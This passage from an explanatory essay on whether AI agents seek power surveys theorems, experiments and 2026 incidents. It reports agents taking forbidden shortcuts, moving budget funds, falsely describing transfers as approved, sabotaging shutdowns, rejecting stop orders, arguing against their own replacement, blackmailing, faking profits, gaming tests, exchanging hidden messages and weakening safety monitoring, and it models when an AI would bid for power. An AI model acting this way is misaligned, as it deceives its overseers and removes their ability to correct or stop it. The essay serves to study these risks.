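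| Permuted interiority | Would satisfy interiority if some outcomes in the other position traded places | More than half the time |

Survival usually gives an agent more power in the sense of inclusion, because a living agent can do nothing, as a dead one does, or do something else. Free information also never shrinks the set of lotteries available to the agent, because the agent can ignore it. Money or computing power may extend the set in every direction if it makes the agent better at achieving whatever it wants. An agent would accept a small enough risk to gain power in this way.

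Permuted inclusion gives the weakest result because the extra options can all favor the same outcome. Suppose one position gives outcomes X, Y and Z fixed probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while another offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping X and Y turns the fixed lottery into the first of these two, so the position with a choice ranks higher under permuted inclusion. But agents that prefer X to Y take the fixed lottery and agents that prefer Y to X take the choice, so random agents split evenly between the positions.

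Tarsney acknowledges that real choices seldom fit the more demanding rankings, because almost every action rules out some options. If the purchasing agent wins the right to sign large contracts, it may also have to accept an auditor who reads its emails. It then gains some options and loses others, so neither position offers every option the other does.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of positions and predict which one most agents would prefer. The proof works for three or more outcomes, and four are enough to show the idea.

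Suppose an agent can choose between two kinds of power. A veto rules out one of the four outcomes and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. A boost raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each.

An easily pleased agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It would veto the bad outcome and be certain of a good one, whereas the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. It would get the outcome it wants a third of the time with the veto and half the time with the boost.

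| Kind of power | Expected utility for an easily pleased agent | Expected utility for a hard-to-please agent |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1 | 1/3 |
| Boost | 5/6 | 1/2 |

Tarsney's definition of a random agent allows nearly all agents to be easily pleased, or nearly all to be hard to please, as long as no outcome is a favourite in advance. A measure that ranks the veto higher than the boost makes the wrong prediction about a population that is hard to please. One that ranks the boost higher is wrong about a population that is easily pleased, and one that ranks them equally is wrong about both.

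The same difference appears in ordinary politics. If four firms bid to resurface the city's roads and three of them are competent, the purchasing agent mainly wants the power to block the fourth. If only one firm owns the right machines, the agent wants enough influence to get that firm's bid approved. Someone who knows only that the agent "seeks power" can't predict which of these it will ask for.

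### Absolute power and a world of rivals

The two agents no longer disagree if they can have absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both then get an expected utility of 1, which is the most any expected utility maximiser can get, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly.

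Convergence therefore predicts most about agents that have a good chance of getting close to absolute power. Even these agents might not try if their prospects were already excellent or the attempt required too great a sacrifice. Convergence predicts much less about an agent in a world with many rivals, where nobody can hope to control everything and pursuing power means giving up other things, such as a quiet life. The city's purchasing agent is in this second situation, so predicting which powers it would want requires knowing its goals in some detail.

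In Tarsney's sense, an agent can also have power without leaving others with less. He imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, all so meek that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also try to take it from others.

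### Are trained goals like random ones?

None of these researchers shows that real AI systems have random goals. Gallow assumes they do for the sake of argument, but grants that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Tarsney says he has not argued that they do. Turner and colleagues note that some relabelled rewards are more likely than others in practice because designers try to specify good ones, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

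*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a later theorem that makes the assumption more realistic by considering only goals consistent with an agent's training and assuming that the trained agent acquires one of them. Turner has argued that a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal. Rewards change a network during training, but the network may pursue something else in a new situation. According to *The Veto Variable*, it is still unknown whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

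Several goals could explain the same good behaviour in training. A purchasing agent that always delivered on time in tests might care about the deliveries, the database that records them, the committee's praise, or only finishing each day's orders. Once it has the job, an agent that cares about the database has a reason to seek control of the records, and one that cares about praise has a reason to manage what the committee hears. An agent that cares only about finishing the day's orders has little reason to want anything more. More power could be useful for three of these four goals, even though the goals are far from random.

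Training can therefore make power-seeking more or less likely than it would be with random goals. It can teach an aversion to deception, which a random goal would almost never include. But developers also train agents for long projects, and an agent that cares about results years ahead is more like the patient agents in Turner and colleagues' theorem than the impatient ones.

In the example with four end states, the chance that an agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on training. Suppose training gives the agent the intended goal, which includes accepting shutdown, 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise leaves it with a random goal. The chance that it avoids shutdown is then three-quarters of 5 per cent, or just under 4 per cent. If training succeeds only half the time, the chance is 37.5 per cent. Tarsney thinks a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power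 is more than enough to worry about, and for an agent that capable, even 4 per cent would be alarming. Only the three-quarters comes from the theorem. Experiments on trained systems are needed to find out how often training fails and what goals agents have when it does.

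## Do current AI agents seek power when they have the chance?

An AI agent that runs short of money for its task can ask for more or take it from somebody else's budget. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office jobs built around choices like this. The jobs included keeping a cloud service within its budget, rolling out a software update and answering support tickets. Each had an official procedure set out in policy documents and a shortcut that, depending on the job, gave the agent money, a more privileged account or more time before an automatic shutdown. These gains are small examples of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

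Each model did each job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program inspected the state of the computer system after every run, so the results do not depend on the agents' own accounts. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table breaks these down by condition.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
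| As baseline, but the agent is watched | 6 |
| As baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Critical task, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The policy allowed the shortcut in two of these conditions, so the 18 cases there were not power-seeking. When the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2 per cent).

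Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect, adding 15.7 percentage points to the baseline rate. In one budget job, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each still needed 500 more cloud credits after trying everything the policy allowed. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 moved exactly 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. The city's purchasing agent would face the same choice if the clinics' budget ran out in November while the parks department still had money.

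### Confusion or calculation?

Confusion about the rules probably explains some of the shortcuts, since vague wording raised their number from 4 to 14, but it can't easily explain most of them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had AI models review the records of all 86 cases, and the models confirmed a deliberate shortcut in 83. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the rule before breaking it.

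The two conditions that permitted the shortcut provide the best evidence of calculation. Agents took it 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it did not. An agent with a general tendency to take extra money or access would have taken it in both conditions, and an agent acting out a story about a scheming machine probably would have too.

Telling agents that the task was critical made no difference, but this is only weak evidence against the expected-utility account, in which a more valuable task justifies a bigger risk. Agents completed 98.9 per cent of the jobs when the official procedure worked, so a shortcut could hardly have improved their completion rate, however important the job was. The account predicts an effect when the task is critical and the official procedure is blocked, and the study did not test that combination.

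The models differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, and together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2 per cent, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it, even when that meant failing at the job. This suggests that being capable and having a goal are not enough to make a model seek power.

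A small follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests that simple measures reduce shortcut-taking. In the three jobs with the most shortcuts, with the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded them to report obstacles, and also when the researchers instead stated the specific rule in the prompt. Giving the agents an official way to record that they were stuck had the same effect, so some had apparently broken the rules because they had no acceptable way to stop.

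Several agents also described their actions inaccurately. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called a transfer "finance-approved" when nobody had approved it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not conclude that such statements were deliberate lies, and they found no coherent planning against the users' interests.

### Administrators with too much access

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them access to all its files. Each run was a chain of ten tasks within one conversation, such as creating a user account with limited rights. They counted it as power-seeking if an agent went beyond what the task needed, for instance by also giving itself lasting access to the machine. Each model completed ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

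Azarm and colleagues tried to separate power-seeking from confusion by telling the agents exactly what their permissions were, showing them their test results and ignoring whether they succeeded. An AI judge read each agent's commands and stated reasoning, and flagged 51 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11, leaving 40, or 1.4 per cent. The researchers also instructed one model to seek power in 40 further runs. The judge flagged all of them, so it could at least recognise blatant cases.

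The table gives the corrected rate of power-seeking and the average scores for two other faults. Gaming the tests means passing them without doing the work.

| Model | Sought power (%) | Gamed the tests (%) | Resisted a change of goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0 |
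| Grok 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Even the corrected figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably includes some cases of confusion. The agents could see the names of later tasks, and this model often started on the next one unasked, guessing what it involved. Azarm and colleagues think its score would have been lower if they had counted such hallucinations separately. Other choices may have made the figures too low. The judge had instructions to overlook unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, and people checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed.

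Agents that struggled with a task sought power more often. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but only 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. This resembles the effect of a blocked procedure in *Instrumental Choices*. Threatening to terminate agents that passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests did not make them seek power more often. With the threat alone, the judge flagged 7 tasks in 700, against 14 in 700 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The threat did change what Claude Opus 4.6 worked on. When its pass rate was 69 per cent, it went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and openly gave the threshold as its reason.

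Grok 4 Fast broke the rules least, partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and so rarely reached the point where other models began to cheat. It also completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks, whereas GPT-5.2 reached 75 per cent. Customers who pay for more persistent models may therefore also get more rule-breaking.

The refusals in the last column are harder to interpret. In some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert with an agreed code, ordering it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, arguing that they came through the user's channel and that an impostor could have copied the code. GPT-5.2 demanded a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately from power-seeking, but an agent that ignores a valid order to stop keeps control it no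 longer has permission to hold.

The agents' suspicion was plausible, since a dishonest supplier might send the city's purchasing agent a forged order to stop work. But if the agent pauses for an hour because of a forgery, some deliveries will be late, whereas if it dismisses a real order from the council as a forgery, the council has lost its main means of control. An agent that paused first and checked afterwards would avoid the worse mistake.

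### Why earlier tests found higher rates

Researchers reported much more misbehaviour in earlier experiments, mostly when they threatened the model's existence. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Partway through a simple task, a message warned the model that its next step would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and finished the task, while others rarely did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

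The models' instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown conflicted. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that traced much of the resistance to this ambiguity. When told plainly that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. Palisade's own clearer instructions also reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put standing instructions there.

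This is good evidence against a survival instinct strong enough to override clear orders. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because a model that sabotages a shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving like Russell's coffee machine, which has no survival instinct either. The follow-up also shows that a plain instruction could stop these models, whereas nothing in Russell's example makes the machine obey one, but a developer would still have to think of the right instruction beforehand.

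Corporate blackmail scenarios, such as those in Kutasov and colleagues' tests, combined a threat to the model with an opportunity to do harm. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed models in fictional companies that planned to replace them, and some models responded with extortion or leaked information. Such scenarios show what a model may do in an extreme case, but the model may only be playing the role the story sets up for it.

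*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a more ordinary setting, as financial managers of a company. The researchers warned them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. The models also had information that their work might not be fully monitored. All four reported the accounts correctly in two profitable years. In the third loss-making year, three of them invented a profit in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. Some also altered the underlying records, and three denied this even when the researchers pointed to the evidence.

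Raising the stakes had no effect in *Instrumental Choices*, but the two studies may differ less than this suggests. The models here had no honest way to avoid dismissal, because a company that has lost money cannot honestly report a profit. In both studies, agents broke the rules mainly when following them meant failing. The exact rates here mean little, though, because each model had only five runs and the prompt stated both the threat and the lack of supervision.

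Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas and asked each model to write a "superficial thought" for users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose to save itself at others' expense in 0.9 per cent of its superficial thoughts and 92.7 per cent of its inner ones. This is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because the instruction to write two sets of thoughts strongly encourages a model to make them differ. One Qwen3 model did the reverse, choosing the harmful option in 25.3 per cent of its superficial thoughts and 1.3 per cent of its inner ones, and it is hard to believe that it was hiding good intentions.

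### Arguing against one's replacement

A bias towards self-preservation could also appear in advice. Suppose the city asks its purchasing agent whether to replace the agent with a system that scores two points higher on standard tests. The agent might reasonably say that two points do not justify the disruption. But if the same model called the two points decisive when told that it was the proposed replacement, the difference would suggest bias.

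*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested whether 23 models would reverse their advice about an upgrade when their role changed. Each model considered 1,000 upgrade decisions twice with the same test scores, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement always had a higher average score, by up to five points. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was in that system's role, but installing the new one when it was in the replacement's role.

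Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their position in more than 40 per cent of cases, depending on whether they were the system in use or its proposed replacement. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reversals were most common when the two systems were nearly equal. In the role of the system in use, models often invented drawbacks of switching that the scenario had not mentioned, then dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the replacement.

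The bias depended on how the prompt described the new system. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B reversed itself 33 per cent of the time at baseline, 17 per cent when the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one, and 39 per cent when the prompt mentioned a competitor. An explicit instruction to accept replacement reduced the rate to 3 per cent. The version without extended reasoning reversed itself 77 per cent of the time at baseline and still did so 32 per cent of the time after that instruction.

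Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to act as outsiders and judge the same scores. The outsiders' verdicts mostly matched the replacement's, so the bias seems to arise mainly when a model defends its own position. But the test can't distinguish an agent that wants to survive from one that is loyal to whatever role it is given. Both would produce much the same pattern, because the better system has the easier case to argue. In either case, the council should not ask the current agent whether to replace it.

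An agent can score low without showing good judgement. In a further test with real products and their published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to most of the replacements offered, including some that scored worse than it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor 89 per cent of the time but accepted a strong Claude model only 27 per cent of the time. A city whose agent behaved like that might keep buying from one company for years.

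### What agents do with power they already have

None of these tests shows how an agent behaves once others have put it in charge. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment in which human volunteers share a resource but one of them has more power. Four copies of the same model draw on a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to $120, so the pool lasts if they take no more than half each round. It collapses if less than $12 remains.

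In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and can each take up to 30 dollars. A boss chooses after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit. A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and can lie about it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models.

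| Model | All equal | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The kings who ruined the pool were not clever tyrants. In each round, a player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind:

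payoff = *z*/3 + *R*/4,

where *z* is the amount the player takes and *R* is the remainder. Suppose the other three take 15 dollars each, leaving 75. A king who also takes 15 earns 5 + 60/4 = 20, and the pool recovers to 120. He can do this in every round and earn 240 in all. A king who takes the whole 75 earns 25 and ends the game. The most profitable plan is to show restraint for eleven rounds and take everything in the last, which brings in 245.

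The kings played by GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of what was left, and the pool collapsed in the first round or soon after. The same model correctly answered all 50 separate questions about sustainable amounts, so it had the knowledge but did not use it. In the surviving runs that Borah shows in detail, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little at first, which looked exactly like good government, and then took a large share in the final round. This is closer to what a strategic political actor would do.

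Borah's rules gave the king his power, so the experiment measures how models use authority, not whether they would seek it. Borah ran each model five times in each condition. The subjects could not talk, punish the king or form a coalition against him, whereas members of a city council can do all three when dealing with a purchasing agent. In the original human experiment, people also behaved worse under kings, though Borah finds that smaller models took three to four times as much as human kings did.

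### Loyalty and imitation among agents

If one AI system audits another, its loyalties matter as well as its competence. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they had information about other models in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned a protective instinct from human writing, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that such studies put models under specialised pressure, and so may overstate how common this behaviour is in ordinary work. Still, an auditor reluctant to get the purchasing agent switched off could protect it without any agreement between them.

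Cheating can spread among agents even when they have no loyalty to each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

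Most of the detailed experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that could read one another's submissions, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted then cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Agents with no example to copy also started cheating when they were told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

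Catching cheats did not always prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated afterwards. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that the example itself shows them a method that works when honest code fails. Both explanations probably contribute, since agents also copied rejected cheats, though less often.

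Warnings from honest colleagues worked better. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

In networks of 256 agents where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem within the same conversation (70 per cent against 32 per cent), but the difference largely vanished when a fresh agent took over with written notes. Cheating seems to depend on what is in an agent's current context, which makes it easier to remove than a lasting goal.

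Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so agents don't always copy the cheating they see. Cheating on a test is not power-seeking, but the experiments show that many agents can end up breaking the same rule without a leader or a plan. If a few of the city's purchasing agents split contracts to avoid approval and the accounting system accepted the results, the others could learn the practice from the files.

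### Incidents outside the laboratory

In 2026, similar behaviour appeared in real use. OpenAI agents began editing a German wiki on 24 May and used it to exchange messages, according to SiliconANGLE. When a moderator deleted their pages in June, backup pages appeared. Some pages helped the agents work out when their sessions were about to end. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it, and that the company classed it as misalignment.

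In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the incident one of Boudry's readers raised. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical accounts in August. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had weakened their usual refusals. According to baronca, in *AI: the swarm is here*, OpenAI said the models had remained narrowly focused on getting the answers to the test.

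OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, including one that falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in October 2026 that the company thought the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it. The blogger thezvi had argued about earlier cases that models that get around restrictions to complete a task are showing an early form of instrumental convergence.

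These two descriptions are compatible. An agent that is too intent on finishing its task has a reason to take whatever access it needs. "Benign" is more doubtful, since the wiki's moderators had to deal with the agents whatever their motives. According to OpenAI, the agents at Hugging Face wanted only the answers. A more ambitious agent would keep its access after finishing the task, or collect access that no current task required.

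It is also hard to tell from the wiki whether bad behaviour spread between agents or came from a tendency they shared. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that it seems to have spread through the messages. But agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may mostly have encouraged agents that were already inclined to do so. The spread was clearer in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents that worked on mathematical proofs. After one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, a shared library stored its false proofs as accepted work, and other agents learned from them. Although the agents had been told not to cheat, 14% did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

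A list of incidents cannot show how common they are. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, but that may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. METR also says the incidents are hard to grade because the public accounts often contain very little information.

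### What a low rate means

Small samples can miss a good deal of misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs of *Instrumental Choices*, but a model that takes them 1.8 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of taking none in that many runs. The official procedure was blocked in only 21 of the runs, and even a model that takes shortcuts 13 per cent of the time under that condition would have about a 5 per cent chance of taking none in 21 runs.

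Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. In the study by Migliarini and colleagues, adding the words "This is an evaluation" cut the bias of the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 33 to 20 per cent and did nothing for the version without extended reasoning. If a model recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, its rate elsewhere is

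true rate = measured rate / (1 − *r*).

With a measured rate of 2 per cent, the true rate would be 4 per cent if the model recognised half the tests and 20 per cent if it recognised nine in ten. Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate. In the shutdown experiments, some models' reasoning raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle, and a model may do things in an apparent game that it would not do in a real task.

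Even an accurate low rate of power-seeking can produce many incidents. OpenAI's monitoring system has reviewed tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, according to AiNews. If one run in 100,000 involved serious power-seeking, ten million runs would contain 100 cases. The 5.1 per cent rate can't be applied to such totals, because *Instrumental Choices* included a temptation in every job and most real tasks have none. But agents in real use also encounter temptations that no researcher thought of, and some have far more access than a simulated office assistant.

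A low rate may also reflect agents' limited capabilities. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

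If the risk is low because a model's capability is limited, its test results may not hold for its successor, even if both have the same goals. The purchasing agent that valued only deliveries would deceive the committee only if its chance of success was above about 90 per cent, so a city that tested it when that chance was 80 per cent would record no power-seeking. If an upgrade then made the agent better at lying and raised its chance of success above the threshold, it would deceive the committee at the first opportunity.

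## Would AI systems fight for power, bargain for it or be given it?

Suppose an AI system has some political skill and some reason to want power. Whether it tries to take power then depends on how much it can achieve by obeying and how likely a bid for power is to succeed. Let its utility be 1 if it achieves everything it wants and 0 if it achieves nothing. If obeying gives it a utility of 0.6, a successful bid 1 and a failed bid 0, then a bid with a probability *p* of success has an expected utility of *p*, which is better than obeying only if *p* is above 0.6.

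People can influence these numbers. If they let the system achieve 0.8 by obeying, it needs a better than 80 per cent chance of success for a bid for power to be worthwhile. If they instead respond mildly to a failed bid, so that the system still achieves 0.3 afterwards, a chance of about 43 per cent is enough.

The threat of punishment does little to deter an AI system that already expects to be shut down. If the city plans to replace its purchasing agent next month with one that has different goals, obeying might be worth only 0.05 to the current agent, on a scale where taking power is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. Any chance of success above 5 per cent would then justify trying to take power, and the city could threaten nothing worse than the shutdown it has already scheduled.

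The calculation also assumes that success brings everything, as it would for an agent with what Tarsney calls absolute power. A purchasing agent could win over the whole council and still face courts, suppliers and a national government. If winning were worth only 0.7 to the agent, it would need about an 86 per cent chance of success.

### Deals that both sides prefer to a fight

An AI system with some chance of winning a fight could instead ask for part of what it wants, and people might agree in order to avoid the damage. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that, under very broad conditions, rational states would both prefer some settlements to a costly and risky fight. Lake and Wan write in *Paradigm Shift* (2025) that scholars have come to understand war as a failure of bargaining.

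Suppose people and an AI both want the same computing power, worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins all of it with probability 0.3, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the AI and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to people. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 leaves both sides better off than a fight.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. He treats the cost of war as the share of resources it destroys. If that share is 20 per cent, fighting is worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to people, so possible deals give the AI between 0.24 and 0.44.

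A peaceful deal need not leave people in control. In the version with fixed costs, an AI with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept no share below 0.7, and people would be better off agreeing than fighting.

### Hidden strength

Deals can fail because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose the AI has found a weakness in people's defences and puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while people put it at 0.3. If each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of what is in dispute by fighting, the AI will accept no share below 0.5 and people will offer it no share above 0.4, so they fight. This happens whenever the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds people's estimate by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.2.

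The AI could tell people how strong it is, but a weak AI would say the same thing to get a better deal. Fearon identifies this incentive to misrepresent strength as part of the problem. Proving its strength can also make the AI weaker, because if it reveals a vulnerability it has found, people will fix it.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely between people and AI. Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test scores into its chance of winning a conflict, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People who believe machines can only be tools may see no chance of losing. AI systems may also draw different conclusions than people do from the same data. Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone would not prevent a deal, since both sides could be equally uncertain. His reasons for expecting disagreement are plausible, but he has no measurements of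 how far apart the two sides' estimates would be.

### Promises that bind nobody

Even when both sides know exactly how strong they are, a deal can also fail if one of them is about to become much stronger. Suppose resources worth 1 are at stake this year and again next year, whoever wins a fight now gets both, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The AI would win with probability 0.3 now but 0.9 next year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 next year, which leaves them 0.2 at most. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would get only 1.2 in total, so they do better to fight now.

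Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 1.4 over the two years and the AI 0.6 to fighting now, which is worth only 0.5 to the AI. But people can get at most 1 this year, so the AI would have to promise to leave them 0.4 next year. Nothing would make it keep that promise next year, when it could insist on leaving them 0.2 or less.

Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming stronger. He thinks AI could cause larger and faster shifts in power, because its abilities sometimes improve in jumps and AI systems increasingly help build their successors. One of his remedies is to cap the growth of AI capabilities. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.5 in the numerical example, people could get up to 1.6 by waiting, and a deal would be possible again.

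Some deals themselves shift power between the parties. An AI that accepts an off switch is weaker in every later negotiation, so it has a reason to refuse even if people offer a lot in return. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the land can use it to demand more.

He also worries that people and AI would find it hard to limit a war once it began. Human armies often respect obvious limits, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians of its own that people could spare in return, and its data centres may be in human cities.

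The same problem can arise without violence. Suppose the council raises the purchasing agent's signing limit in return for a promise of full reports. A year later, the council depends on the agent's records, so dismissing the agent for breaking the promise would do the council too much harm. The council would be safer if it kept its own copy of the records, because the agent would then gain less power over it.

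### Contracts and property for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more valuable to both sides by allowing capable AI systems to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, and they think political rights are probably unnecessary.

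Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system has unwanted goals, the developer has a commercial reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein count switching off and retraining as attacks on the AI. An attack by the AI is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. They illustrate the situation with these payoffs:

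| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. A right not to be switched off might help, but only under favourable conditions. The right would have to transfer more than 1,000 from people to the AI to make obedience worthwhile, while still leaving people more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. This is possible if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999.

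Trade is different because it creates new value. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce such a small contract. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would bring. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

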